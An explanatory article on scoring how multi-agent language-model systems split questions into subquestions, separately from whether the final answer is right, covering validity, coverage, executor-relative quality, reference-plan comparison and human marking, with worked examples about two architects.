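# Scoring task decomposition separately from final answers in multi-agent systems

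## What does it mean to score a decomposition apart from the answer?

Task decomposition means splitting a hard question into smaller ones that separate workers can answer. In many AI systems, one language model now writes the subquestions, other models (or other copies of the same model) answer them, and a last step combines the answers. Developers mostly grade such a system on its final answer, which is easiest to check, but they can't tell from that grade alone whether the subquestions were good. Scoring the decomposition apart from the answer means reading the subquestions and grading their quality, whether or not the final answer is correct.

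### One question, three roles

An agent is a language model with its own instructions and often some tools, such as web search. The *planner* is the agent that writes the decomposition, which consists of the subquestions, their order, and their dependencies. Suppose somebody asks who was older on the day their building opened, the architect of the Sydney Opera House or the architect of the Guggenheim Museum in Bilbao. A sensible planner would write three subquestions for each building: who designed it, what that architect's date of birth is, and when the building opened. Only the second depends on another answer, because it requires the architect's name.

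An *executor* answers a subquestion. For Sydney, the executors should return Jørn Utzon, April 1918 and October 1973, and for Bilbao, Frank Gehry, February 1929 and October 1997. The *composer* turns the sub-answers into a final answer, here with two subtractions and a comparison. Utzon was 55 and Gehry was 68, so the answer is Gehry.

Papers use other names for these roles. *Rethinking Decomposition* (Liao, Gill and colleagues, 2026), which studies how to translate plain-language questions into database queries, uses the terms decomposer, solvers and composer. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models manage other models. Its orchestrator, or "main agent", both plans and composes, and its subagents are the executors. *Think Big, Search Small* (Cai, Zhao and Li, 2026) keeps all three roles separate. Its main agent sends out sub-queries, and each sub-agent starts with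 only its own sub-query. A separate model then writes the final answer from the original question, the sub-queries and the sub-agents' short reports, without seeing any agent's reasoning.

The executors in this design do not see the plan, so Cai and colleagues require every sub-query to make sense without it. Instead of "What is that architect's date of birth?", the planner has to write "What is Jørn Utzon's date of birth?" It can only do that after the first reply has arrived, which is why their main agent works in rounds.

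*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early decomposition method that needs only one model. In the decomposition stage, the model receives a few examples of problems split into easier ones, followed by the new problem, and writes a list of subquestions. In the solving stage, it answers the subquestions in order. Each prompt contains some worked examples, the earlier subquestions with their answers, and the next subquestion. The original problem comes last, so the last reply is the final answer and no separate composer is needed. In the paper's opening example, a word problem, the model first writes the subquestion "How long does each trip take?", answers that a trip takes 5 minutes, and then receives the original problem with that answer already in the prompt. A mistake in an early answer is carried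 into later prompts in the same way. On one toy task, the model, from the GPT-3 family, split every list of words correctly and still got some of the final answers wrong.

Least-to-most prompting lets the solver see the whole problem by the end. *Factored cognition* is the study of whether hard thinking can instead be done by many workers who each see only a small, self-contained part. The name comes from the research organisation Ought, whose *Factored Cognition* explains the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes at a computer to answer a question, and can hand up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of themselves. Each copy has 15 minutes of its own time and 100 assistants, and so on down. The problem is to work out what such a tree of workers could and could not do. Ought was interested in this for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.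 Machine-learning systems can learn to imitate short, explicit pieces of thinking, and Ought also argues that such pieces make a model's reasoning easier to supervise. However, the arrangement depends heavily on whoever writes the subquestions, because a worker who does not know the larger question cannot notice that their own part is irrelevant to it.

### Outcome scores, decomposition scores and step marks

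An *outcome score* depends only on whether the final answer is right. Liao and colleagues run their system's database query and a reference query written by experts, then compare the results. Where no reference exists, a language model can act as judge. *trajectory-judge* (2026) sets up one such judge for customer-support agents and shows it only the customer's goal and the agent's reply. The judge is instructed not to treat the absence of the agent's steps as evidence of failure. A second judge sees the entire run and is warned that a faulty procedure can still produce a correct reply.

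A *decomposition score* is a mark for the subquestions, regardless of the final answer. The marker needs only the original question and the list of subquestions, so in principle the mark can be ready before any executor starts work. It depends mostly on validity and coverage. A subquestion is *valid* if it is a relevant and logically correct step towards answering the original question, and the list has good *coverage* if the subquestions together include everything the original question requires. Liao and colleagues had people check 258 subquestions from 82 decomposed database questions for validity and relevance. Gao and colleagues have a language model give the orchestrator separate marks for decomposition, delegation and aggregation.

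*OrchestraBench* (2026) scores a decomposition by comparing it with a reference decomposition. In a small experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved arithmetic problems of the form (a op b) op (c op d), which break naturally into three steps. One policy told the model to decompose the problem, and the other had it answer in a single step. All 40 runs across the two policies gave the right final answer, so the answers alone could not distinguish the policies. But the share of reference sub-results that could be recovered from the run was 1.00 under the decomposing policy and 0.37 under the single-step policy. This is not evidence that models plan badly, because the problems were easy and the single-step policy was never meant to produce a plan.

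Scoring a chain of reasoning step by step is different from scoring a decomposition, though the two look similar. The practice grew out of mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) reported errors in the final answer separately from errors in the reasoning. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues then paid people to label about 800,000 steps in solutions written by a model built on GPT-4. The labelers marked a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, and negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable. They could mark a step neutral if it was technically valid but a poor suggestion, and the team left open whether to count neutral labels as good or bad.

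The choice of step therefore affects step marking, but only weakly. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) leaves it out of its definition, under which a step is erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. If a planner added "How tall is the Opera House?" to the list above and an executor looked up the height correctly, the step would pass because it is true and well supported, although a decomposition score would mark the subquestion down as irrelevant. The two kinds of scoring can overlap, since training can make step markers more alert to bad set-ups. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) found that step-marking models trained on formal planning problems got better at catching "modeling errors", such as an unjustified constraint that changes the task, whereas other step markers mainly caught mistakes in carrying out the task.

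### The four cases

A decomposition is *sound* if all its subquestions are valid and together they cover the original question. Both sound and unsound decompositions can lead to right or wrong answers, and the two architects can supply all four cases.

The plan above is sound and led to the right answer. If an executor following the same plan misreports Gehry's year of birth as 1949, the composer calculates that Gehry was 48 at the opening and answers Utzon, which is wrong even though the decomposition is sound. If the planner forgets the opening dates and asks only for names and dates of birth, the composer picks Utzon because he was born earlier, so the decomposition is unsound and the answer is wrong. If the planner instead asks when construction *began*, the executors correctly report 1959 and 1993, and the composer calculates that Utzon was about 40 and Gehry 64. The system then gives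 the right answer, Gehry, even though the plan was for a different question.

How much the mismatched cases matter depends on how common they are. In an invented example, 80 out of 100 runs have sound decompositions, and 70% of those end in a right answer. The other 20 have unsound decompositions, and 40% of those still end in a right answer.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
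| Sound decomposition | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Unsound decomposition | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The system's accuracy is 64%. Of the 64 right answers, 8 came from faulty decompositions, and of the 36 wrong answers, 24 came from sound decompositions.

A developer without decomposition scores might use the outcome as a stand-in, labelling a decomposition sound if the answer was right and unsound if it was wrong. These labels would be correct for 68 runs, the 56 in the top left of the table and the 12 in the bottom right. Labelling every decomposition sound, regardless of the outcome, would be correct for 80.

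That comparison slightly understates how informative the outcome is. Across all runs, 20% of decompositions are unsound. The share is 33% (12 of 36) after a wrong answer and 12.5% (8 of 64) after a right one. The developer who calls every decomposition sound finds no faults, while the one who goes by outcomes finds 12 of the 20 but also raises 24 false alarms.

Let *s* be the share of decompositions that are sound, *p* the success rate of sound ones and *q* the success rate of unsound ones. The outcome label, which calls a decomposition sound when the final answer is correct, is right in a share *sp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*) of runs. Calling every decomposition sound is right in a share *s*. The outcome label is more accurate only when (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*) is larger than *s*(1 − *p*), meaning that most wrong answers come from unsound decompositions. Its accuracy also depends on the executor. If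 80% of a planner's decompositions are sound, and a better executor raises their success rate to 95% while unsound ones still succeed 40% of the time, the label becomes right in 88 runs out of 100, even though the planner has not changed.

Real systems sometimes produce right answers by poor routes. *AgentLens* (2026) examines the whole working process of coding agents, not only their plans. It classed some successful runs as "Lucky Passes", and their share of successful runs ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models.

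### Who needs the separate score

To fix a bug, a developer needs to know which component to repair. In the invented example, someone who rewrites the planner's instructions after every wrong answer is working on the wrong component two times out of three, and will never look at the 8 runs where the planner failed but the final answer was still correct. Better tools for tracing errors to their source exist, but they require extra models, labels or runs. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) concludes that agents that share a single outcome lack a reliable signal of their own mistakes that is easy to obtain.

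The same problem is more serious in training, because the training process acts on every label. If the planner is rewarded for the outcome, 24 sound decompositions in the example go unrewarded and 8 unsound ones receive full reward. Sound decompositions still get more reward on average, since they succeed 70% of the time and unsound ones 40%, so one remedy is to average over many runs. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) tries each decomposition with several arrangements of the later work and scores it by the mean result. Averaging reduces the effect of bad luck among the executors, but it doesn't penalize the plan to find out when construction began, which reaches the right answer whenever its executors do their job. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) gives the decision to delegate its own reward, but only if the whole task succeeds, so that plan would be rewarded too.

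There is some evidence that rewarding correct answers reached through bad reasoning does harm. Lightman and colleagues trained small reward models, which learn to predict whether a solution is correct, on identical sets of solutions with different labels. Some labels came from checking the final answer. Others came from a large model that grades individual steps, used here to judge each solution as a whole. The second kind worked noticeably better, which they attributed to solutions that reach the correct answer through incorrect reasoning, since a final-answer check marks these as correct. The experiment concerned steps in mathematics, not subquestions, so it supports the worry about planners only by analogy.

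The case for human oversight starts with the amount of work to check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* shows a proof plan laid out as a graph of sub-theorems, with agents working on them in parallel. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Barry Zhang, Tianyi Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof. Hardly anyone could read all of that work, but nobody has to, because the proof checker Lean confirms that each piece is correct and that the pieces fit together. No comparable checker exists for a market analysis or a literature review split among 1,000 agents, so people can check some of the pieces but have to trust the plan for combining them.

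Zhang, Roy and Yang (2026), in *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation*, set out what that trust requires when a language model has written a database query. Checking in pieces helps, since people in their study caught 91% of the errors in split queries and 36% in whole ones. But correct pieces guarantee a correct whole only if the decomposition meets three conditions. The pieces must recombine into exactly the original query, each piece must describe its inputs the same way as the pieces that supply them, and the last piece must be required to answer the user's actual question. A reviewer who looks at one piece at a time cannot see whether these conditions hold. Zhang and colleagues meet the first by splitting queries with fixed rewriting rules, because a language model might silently change the query. A planner that writes its subquestions in English cannot guarantee that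 they recombine into the original question. Someone reviewing the plan about construction dates could confirm that all six sub-answers are true and approve the result without noticing that none of them concerns the day either building opened.

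## What makes a decomposition good, and good for whom?

Researchers who list the qualities of a good decomposition mostly agree on the basics. *Agent-Oriented Planning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) sets three requirements. Each subtask must be one that a single available agent can resolve, the subtasks together must include all the necessary information from the original question, and no subtask may be irrelevant or a duplicate. Others add requirements about order and size. The combined list has six criteria: validity, coverage, no redundancy, correct dependencies, self-containedness and suitable size. A reader can check most of these against the original question alone. Self-containedness and size depend on who will answer the subtasks, and researchers disagree about whether a score should account for that.

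### Six criteria and how plans fail them

A subquestion can sound relevant and still fail on *validity*. Suppose a planner has to find out which of two architects was older on the day their own building opened. It might ask which building opened first. That answer is easy to find but doesn't help, because the order of the openings doesn't determine how old either architect was.

*Coverage* is a property of the whole set of subquestions, so marking them one at a time cannot measure it. The sound plan for the two architects has six subquestions, and there are 63 possible plans that keep at least one of them. Every subquestion in those plans is valid, but only the plan with all six covers everything the question requires. A marker who averages the validity of the subquestions would give all 63 plans full marks. This would also encourage short lists, since each extra subquestion is another chance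 to lose marks.

Checking the parts of a decomposition separately can miss errors that come from how the parts combine. Zhang and colleagues split database queries into pieces and had GPT-5.6 Sol check them. In one query, a piece kept rows that had no match in another table, and a later piece grouped the results in a way that turned each of those rows into a false extra line. Each piece looked right on its own and the model passed both, but it rejected the query when it read the whole. Splitting still helped overall. Of 243 wrong queries, the model caught 97 when it checked the pieces and 61 when it checked whole queries, though it had missed 13 of those 61 when checking the pieces.

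*Redundancy* mostly wastes work. If a plan has one subtask to find when the Opera House opened and another to find the year it was inaugurated, two executors look up the same fact. If they return different dates, the composer also has to choose between them. Li and colleagues distinguish this from keeping several agents that can do the same job, which they consider necessary in case one becomes unavailable.

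*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) gives the most detailed list of faults in the *dependencies*. It proposes Graph Harness, a design that runs agents from a fixed graph of steps. In its example, agents fixing a bug in a Python project search two modules, read a file from each, analyse the cause, try two alternative patches, run the tests, update the documentation and write a report. If the planner omits the link between reading the authentication file and the analysis, the analysis can start before any agent has read that file. A needless link, such as making one search wait for the other, only wastes time. The planner can also set the wrong condition for moving on. The tests need only one working patch, so if the planner requires both, the system may keep retrying a patch that cannot work.

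Wei also counts steps that are too small or too large as planning faults. Splitting "read the file" into finding it, opening it and reading its lines adds handovers without making anything easier. Merging the two searches into one step prevents them from running in parallel, and if the step fails, it is unclear which search went wrong.

Software can catch only some of these mistakes. In Wei's design, a check before the start finds circular dependencies and unreachable steps. Further checks during the run are supposed to expose missing links, because a step that starts too early has incomplete input, but this works only if the checks can detect that an analysis used only half the files. A needless link passes every check because the graph is well formed. Repairing needless links, wrong conditions or badly sized steps requires a new plan.

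Wei ran no experiments, so the list does not show how common each fault is. *OrchBench* (2026), which evaluates plans in isolation, gives a partial answer. As generated plans grew larger, they mostly still scored well on coverage, but their subtasks overlapped more and their dependencies were less clean. One of its rules requires a plan with *N* tasks to have at least *N* − 1 links, the minimum that connects them all. The architects' plan has exactly six links if the final comparison counts as a seventh task. A plan that put the same seven tasks in a single chain in the wrong order would also have six links, so counting links can reveal that a plan is disconnected but not that its tasks are wrongly connected.

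A subquestion is *self-contained* if it makes sense without the rest of the plan, as Cai and colleagues require of their sub-queries. Naming the subject is not always enough. An executor asked "When did the Guggenheim Museum open?" without knowing that the question concerns Bilbao may answer 1959, the year the New York museum opened. Gehry was 30 that year, so the composer would conclude that Utzon was the older of the two. Zhang and colleagues have a language model rate a similar property. They give the model a piece of the query without the user's question, and it scores the piece 3 if it is a natural unit with a clear name and 0 if it makes no sense alone, such as half of a condition.

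### Thresholds for coverage and size

*EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) turns some of these criteria into formulas. It presents a framework for running agents on small language models, such as the smaller Qwen2.5 models. Coverage is the share of the question's aspects that the subtasks address. Granularity is the average complexity of the subtasks, and parallelism is the share of subtasks that depend on no other. It defines a good decomposition as one with coverage above 0.90 and granularity between 4 and 7. Parallelism must also be above 0 if the decomposition is meant to run at least partly in parallel.

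These thresholds are less exact than they look. Missing one aspect out of ten gives a coverage of exactly 0.90, which fails, so a question with ten aspects or fewer needs complete coverage. With 20 aspects, the planner can miss one and still pass, however important that aspect is. Granularity is an average, so a plan with two subtasks of complexity 1 and two of complexity 10 scores 5.5 and passes, even though no subtask is a suitable size. In EffGen, the planner also estimates the complexity of its own subtasks, using a prompt template that shows 5.0 as the sample value. The parallelism threshold excludes almost nothing, because any plan without circular dependencies has at least one subtask that depends on no other, so even a strict sequence of five subtasks scores 0.2.

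Srivastava and colleagues had people evaluate decompositions of 500 complex tasks. Average coverage ranged from 0.92 for sequential plans to 0.96 for hierarchical ones, and the success rate rose with it, from 84.1% to 91.2%. Average granularity was between 5.2 and 6.3 for every type of plan. All these averages lie inside the recommended ranges, so they cannot show that plans outside the ranges do worse. The success rate also depends partly on how well the executors did their work.

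Rules for how large a subtask should be contradict one another. *SPOQ* (2026), on software engineering with several agents, scores a plan by the share of its tasks that should take between one and four hours. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) instead gives each agent a single step, and SPOQ's rule would presumably score such a plan zero. A million separate calls create a million chances to fail, but according to the paper, one long call also becomes less likely to stay correct as it gets longer. Single steps are easier to check and correct, and the method relies on this.

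*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) lists the trade-offs between narrow and wide subtasks. Very narrow subtasks may help a worker focus and keep repairs local, but they can introduce handover errors and fragment the context. Wide subtasks need fewer handovers but longer prompts, and they may force work that could have run in parallel into a sequence. The right balance depends on how well the worker handles a long prompt or a brief handover. A rule that sizes subtasks in hours also depends on the worker, so it has to specify whose hours it means.

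### Quality relative to an executor

One approach is to define a decomposition's quality relative to an executor. *V*(*D*, *E*) is then the probability of a correct answer when executor *E* works from decomposition *D*, with the composer held fixed. The rival view is that the quality of *D* depends only on the task, and that a weak executor is a separate problem.

The two views disagree when executors rank the same plans differently. In an invented example, one plan has three broad subquestions and another has nine narrow ones. Every sub-answer has to be right, and errors are independent. A weak executor gets 80% of the broad subquestions right and 97% of the narrow ones, so it succeeds 51% of the time with the first plan (0.80³) and 76% with the second (0.97⁹). A strong executor gets 99% and 99.5% right, so it succeeds 97% of the time with the broad plan and 96% with the narrow one. The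 weak executor does better with the narrow plan and the strong one does slightly better with the broad plan, so no ranking that ignores the executor can be correct for both.

Li and colleagues give an example with real tools, in which a user asks how much tin to add to 100 kg of copper to lower its melting point to 800 °C. A planner might begin with the subtask "Determine the melting point of tin and copper". This is valid and clear, but a search agent may handle it badly because it combines two lookups, so the planner should split it into one search per metal. An agent that already had both melting points would not need the split. Li and colleagues' first requirement, that some available agent can resolve each subtask, already makes a decomposition's quality depend on the team.

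Zhang and colleagues build this dependence into a formula, with a checker in the executor's place. Exact recombination into the original query remains an absolute condition. Beyond that, they want pieces that are simple for the checker, meaningful in terms of the question and few in number, and they trade these aims against one another. A profile of the checker sets a limit for each feature of a piece, such as two joins between tables or 150 tokens of text. Estimated reliability falls as a piece exceeds these limits, and with the settings in their experiments, four joins against a limit of two would halve it. If *F*(*b*) is the reliability of piece *b*, the score of a decomposition with *n* distinct pieces is

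*U* = *e*^(−μ*n*) × *F*(*b*₁) × *F*(*b*₂) × … × *F*(*b*ₙ),

where μ is the price of one more judgment. Splitting piece *b* into *b*₁ and *b*₂ is worthwhile only if log *F*(*b*₁) + log *F*(*b*₂) − log *F*(*b*) is greater than μ. Once every piece is within the checker's limits, further splitting can only lower the score.

They set the default limits from earlier research on common errors and their own judgment. To test the effect of size, they scaled all the limits up or down and had GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra check 305 queries. At the finest setting, which averaged 7.9 pieces per query, each model rejected 27 to 35 percentage points more of the wrong queries than when it read them whole, but accepted 29 to 35 points fewer of the correct ones. The best size depended on the model, but size made little difference to the average of these two rates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The two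 effects nearly cancelled out for those models, and their averages varied by less than 3 points across all sizes. GPT-5.6 Sol had a clear best size, at least 5.2 points ahead of any other.

### Training a planner against its executor

The most direct test of the executor-relative view is *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026). In programming by example, a system is given a few inputs with their outputs and has to find a program that turns each input into its output. The paper's planner predicts an intermediate result, called a subgoal, and its executor, called a "synthesizer", writes one step of the program to reach it. The two alternate until the program is complete.

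One of their examples turns the list [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4]. The reference program subtracts 2 from every number, keeps the positive results and doubles them, so the first reference subgoal is [7, −1, 2, −2, −1]. A planner trained only to imitate reference subgoals predicts [7, 0, 2, 3, −1] instead. Three of the five numbers match, so this counts as a small error in training. But the executor cannot produce this list, because no operation in the programming language leads to it from the input. The input contains two 1s, and the prediction turns one of them into 0 and the other into −1.

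Zenkner and colleagues add a second training signal that comes from the executor. They first train the executor, then freeze it so that it no longer changes. At each training step the planner produces two subgoals for the same situation, one sampled at random from its predictions and one that is its top choice. The executor's response determines the reward for each:

*R*(*O*) = −CE(Synth(*I*, *O*), *p*\*).

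Here *O* is the proposed subgoal, *I* is the current input and *p*\* is the next step of the reference program. The cross-entropy, CE, falls as the probability the executor assigns to *p*\* rises. If *p*\* were a single symbol, the reward would be −0.11 at a probability of 0.9 and −1.20 at a probability of 0.3. Training makes the sampled subgoal more likely if its reward is higher than that of the top choice, and less likely if it is lower. The reward does not depend on the reference subgoal, although training also keeps the ordinary imitation loss.

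They compared this planner with one trained by imitation alone, using the same executor for both. All the models were small transformers trained from scratch. The table gives percentages for two list-processing languages, DeepCoder and LambdaBeam, on tasks similar to those in training.

| | Subgoal matches the reference | Executor writes the reference step | Whole task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder, imitation only | 79.2 | 73.0 | 66.5 |
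| DeepCoder, with executor's signal | 31.7 | 87.2 | 73.6 |
| LambdaBeam, imitation only | 69.9 | 54.2 | 58.5 |
| LambdaBeam, with executor's signal | 33.7 | 61.9 | 64.9 |

The planner that matched the reference more often was worse for the executor, a result Zenkner and colleagues call the accuracy paradox. The paradox also held on longer programs, where the executor's signal raised the share of solved tasks from 33.3% to 40.7% in DeepCoder and from 28.5% to 32.5% in LambdaBeam.

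On DeepCoder, the executor got 87.2% of steps right with the solver-aware planner, but only 31.7% of that planner's subgoals matched the reference. Even if every matching subgoal succeeded, the other 55.5 points must have come from subgoals that differed from the reference, so at least 81% of those led the executor to the right step. With the imitating planner, the executor failed on 27.0% of steps, but only 20.8% of subgoals differed from the reference, so at least 8% of the matching subgoals failed. A score based on agreement with the reference would misjudge both the differing subgoals that succeeded and the matching ones that failed.

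However, the reference subgoals worked well when the executor received them exactly. Zenkner and colleagues also replaced the planner with an oracle that supplied the reference subgoal at every step. With the same executor and search method, the oracle solved 94.7% of the DeepCoder tasks and 89.6% of the LambdaBeam tasks, far more than either trained planner. Copying the reference perfectly would therefore be an excellent strategy for this executor, but imperfect copying is risky because a slightly wrong subgoal can be impossible to reach.

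Even perfect copying sometimes failed. Out of 2,000 test tasks in each language, including the longer programs, the solver-aware planner solved an average of 63 in DeepCoder and 110 in LambdaBeam that the oracle did not. Fewer than 2% of these solutions matched the reference program in DeepCoder, and none did in LambdaBeam. In one task, the reference program had five steps, including a chain of subtractions that the executor could not complete even when given every subgoal. The solver-aware planner led the same executor to a different program with four steps. On the tasks that the planner solved and the oracle did not, *V* was higher for the planner's decomposition, even though a comparison with the reference would have marked it as wrong.

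The executor's signal was not enough by itself to train the planner. When Zenkner and colleagues removed the imitation loss, the share of subgoals that matched the reference fell to between 2% and 9% during training. The planner had found degenerate subgoals from which the executor could still often write the correct step on training tasks (58% to 60% of the time in DeepCoder). This success did not carry over to new tasks, and the system solved fewer than 20% of them (based on a single training run). Although reference subgoals are a flawed measure of quality, they kept the planner producing subgoals for which the executor's response was informative.

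The method applies more narrowly than its headline result suggests. The programs are short and the languages small. The planner doesn't have to match the reference subgoals, but its reward still requires a reference program. Each subgoal is rewarded for one step at a time, so the size of the steps still follows the reference. In a third language, RobustFill, the task fixes the order of the steps, and both planners solved 94.1% of tasks. Zenkner and colleagues had predicted this, since an executor's preferences cannot matter when there is only one way to divide the work.

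A test with a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, found a difference in the same direction. After equal amounts of extra training, the planner with the executor's signal solved 69 of 200 DeepCoder tasks, and the imitating planner solved 61. Of the 18 tasks that only one planner solved, 13 went to the first and 5 to the second. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in ten, so this result adds only a little to the evidence from the small models.

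### Planning cost and splitting as needed

People also seem to choose subgoals that suit how they plan. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to post a letter after work but rarely goes straight from work to the post office, so would have to work out a route. If they know the way to a café and can easily plan the route from there, going via the café takes less planning, even if the walk is slightly longer.

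In their model, the value of heading for a subgoal is the expected value of −|π| − *t*, where |π| is the length of the route and *t* is the time spent finding it. A good set of subgoals has a high average value across all the journeys a person might need to make. Unlike *V*(*D*, *E*), this measure includes planning time. Two decompositions that both lead to the goal every time have the same *V*, even if one takes far more planning time.

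The model also has to include the planner's search method, because that can determine whether a subgoal helps. Correa and colleagues simulated the same journey across a grid using different search methods, with and without the same midpoint subgoal. The subgoal reduced the computation needed for breadth-first search, which examines every place one step away, then every place two steps away, and so on. In open space the area this search covers grows with the square of the distance, so two searches of half the length cover roughly half as much ground as one long search. The subgoal also reduced the computation for a related method that searches to a limited depth and then raises the limit. It made a random walk slower, because a random walker often reaches the goal without passing through the midpoint.

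In an experiment with 806 people and 30 networks of connected places, this model matched people's choices of subgoals better than rival theories of how an ideal planner would decompose a task. An even better match was the simple rule of picking places with high betweenness centrality, which lie on many of the shortest routes between other places. Under the model, this rule is justified as an approximation that takes little computation, so people may get most of the benefit without doing the full calculation. They also have an advantage over the planner in a multi-agent system, because they plan for themselves, an executor they know well.

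A planner that does not know what its executor can do can adjust the subtasks after seeing the executor's results. ADaPT, a language-model method from 2023, introduced decomposition "as needed". *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes it as refining a decomposition according to the executor's outcomes, which adjusts the amount of work in each unit. The planner then needs no fixed threshold for subtask size, which is useful because a subtask that one executor can do directly may take another several operations. But any such method depends on noticing failures, so if an executor confidently answers 1959 for the wrong Guggenheim, the planner has no reason to change the decomposition.

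### The case for leaving the executor out

One argument for scoring the decomposition alone is that *V* changes whenever the executor does. A team that replaces its executor every few months could not compare this year's planner with last year's, or tell whether a higher score came from better subquestions. Zenkner and colleagues acknowledge that their planner needs retraining whenever the executor changes, which is a practical version of this problem.

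A high *V* also does not make a plan readable. If an executor happens to respond well to odd subquestions, a planner trained on the executor's success may learn to write them, and a person reviewing the plan may be unable to follow it. The collapse without the imitation loss shows that a planner can find subgoals that help an executor in training but are otherwise meaningless. That example shows only the extreme form of the risk, since Zenkner and colleagues did not test whether people could follow the subgoals of their successful planner.

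On easy tasks, *V* can also miss the difference between splitting a problem and answering it in one step. In the arithmetic experiment in *OrchestraBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right every time with either method, so the estimate of *V* is 1 for both. But only splitting the problem left intermediate steps that somebody could delegate, audit or use to recover from an error. Anyone who wants those benefits has to score them separately.

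Supporters of executor-relative scoring can reply that a score based on a reference decomposition depends on whoever wrote the reference, and that a task may have several good decompositions that look nothing alike. Leaving the executor out also makes the size criterion arbitrary, as the conflict between one step and four hours shows. A compromise would be to average *V* over a fixed, published set of executors, perhaps including people. Scores would then be comparable from one year to the next, but only for executors that resemble those in the set.

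*HybridFlow* (2025), which routes subtasks between local and cloud models, takes a position between the two. It treats a planner's quality as a function of both the plan's intrinsic soundness and the executors' success with it. These are better reported as two marks, because a single combined mark could be the same for plans that need different fixes. With reliable executors, the plan that asked when construction began has a *V* close to 1 for the two architects, although two of its six subquestions are invalid and need to be replaced. A sound plan can have a low *V* because its subquestions are too hard for the available executor, and it may only need smaller subquestions or a better executor.

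## How are decompositions scored, and how reliable are the scores?

Developers mainly score decompositions by comparing the plan with a reference plan, asking people to mark it, asking a language model to mark it against a rubric, or recording which types of error it contains. These scores can be tested for agreement, meaning that different markers give the same decomposition about the same mark, and for prediction, meaning that decompositions with higher marks succeed more often when executors carry them out. A score can pass one test and fail the other. For example, everyone who counts the words in a plan gets the same number, but that number probably predicts poorly whether the plan will work.

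### Comparison with a reference plan

A reference plan is a decomposition that the developers accept as correct before the test starts. To compare it with a new plan, they treat both as graphs, in which each subtask is a node and each dependency is a directed edge. Software then looks for nodes that appear in both. *Precision* is the share of the new plan's nodes that are also in the reference, and *recall* is the share of the reference's nodes that are also in the new plan. The F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only if both are high. The same formulas work for edges, which match if they connect the same two nodes in the same direction.

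In this example, the reference is the sound plan for the two architects. It has seven nodes, including the final comparison, and six edges. For each building, one edge goes from the architect's name to the date of birth, one from the date of birth to the comparison, and one from the opening date to the comparison.

Suppose a planner omits the opening dates. Its plan has five nodes, all in the reference, so node precision is 5/5, node recall is 5/7 and node F1 is 0.83. Its four edges also match, so edge precision is 4/4, edge recall is 4/6 and edge F1 is 0.80.

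Another planner asks who designed each building, when it opened and how old the architect was that day, and leaves the composer to compare the two ages. This plan is sound, and it also has seven nodes and six edges. Five of the nodes match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.71. None of the edges match, because each starts or ends at a question about an architect's age, which the reference doesn't include.

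| Plan | Sound? | Node F1 | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Asks for each architect's age on opening day | Yes | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Forgets the opening dates | No | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Asks when construction began | No | 0.71 | 0.67 |

The plan that omits the opening dates scores higher than the sound alternative on both measures. The plan about construction ties with the sound alternative on nodes and beats it on edges. It could score even higher if the software matches subquestions by their wording, since "When did construction of the Opera House begin?" is worded much like "When did the Opera House open?" If the software accepts that match for both buildings, the plan gets full marks.

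In *Advancing Agentic Systems*, Gabriel, Ahmad and Jeyakumar (2024) proposed an early set of such measures for language-model agents: a node F1, a "structural similarity index" that covers both nodes and edges, and a tool F1 for the tools the system picks. They sampled 50 task graphs from an existing collection and wrote more than 250 small Python functions to stand in for the tools. The tool F1 can be perfect even if the system calls the right tools in the wrong order, so it needs to be paired with a structural measure.

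Anyone who runs the same software on the same plans gets the same score, so markers will rarely disagree, but experts can disagree about what the reference should be. An expert who thought in terms of ages would have written the alternative plan, and the original would have had an edge F1 of zero. Developers can score a plan against the closest of several references, but only if someone thinks of the alternatives in advance. Even a close match doesn't guarantee a useful plan, as Zenkner and colleagues showed with their accuracy paradox.

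### Human markers

People can score a decomposition without a reference and can recognise a sound plan even if they would have written a different one. How much they agree depends on the criterion. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) measured this agreement for fact-checking in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*. Their system splits a sentence into subclaims, and a verifier model compares each one with evidence. In the simplest setting, the system accepts the sentence only if the verifier finds every subclaim supported. The subclaims correspond to subquestions and the verifier to the executor.

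Three of the co-authors marked the output of four decomposition methods on 25 longer texts (429 sentences). They answered yes or no on five criteria, without knowing which method had produced which subclaims.

| Criterion | What the annotators had to judge | All three agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Whether a reliable source could confirm or refute the subclaim | 81.9% | 0.7 |
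| Coherence | Whether it keeps the meaning of the sentence | 73.6% | 0.5 |
| Clarity | Whether it makes sense alone and is not trivial | 81.2% | 0.7 |
| Completeness | Whether the subclaims include every checkable fact | 80.8% | 0.5 |
| Uniqueness | Whether they avoid repeating the same fact | 92.9% | 0.9 |

Kappa corrects agreement for luck. If *A* is the observed rate of agreement between pairs of annotators and *C* is the rate expected by chance, then

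κ = (*A* − *C*)/(1 − *C*).

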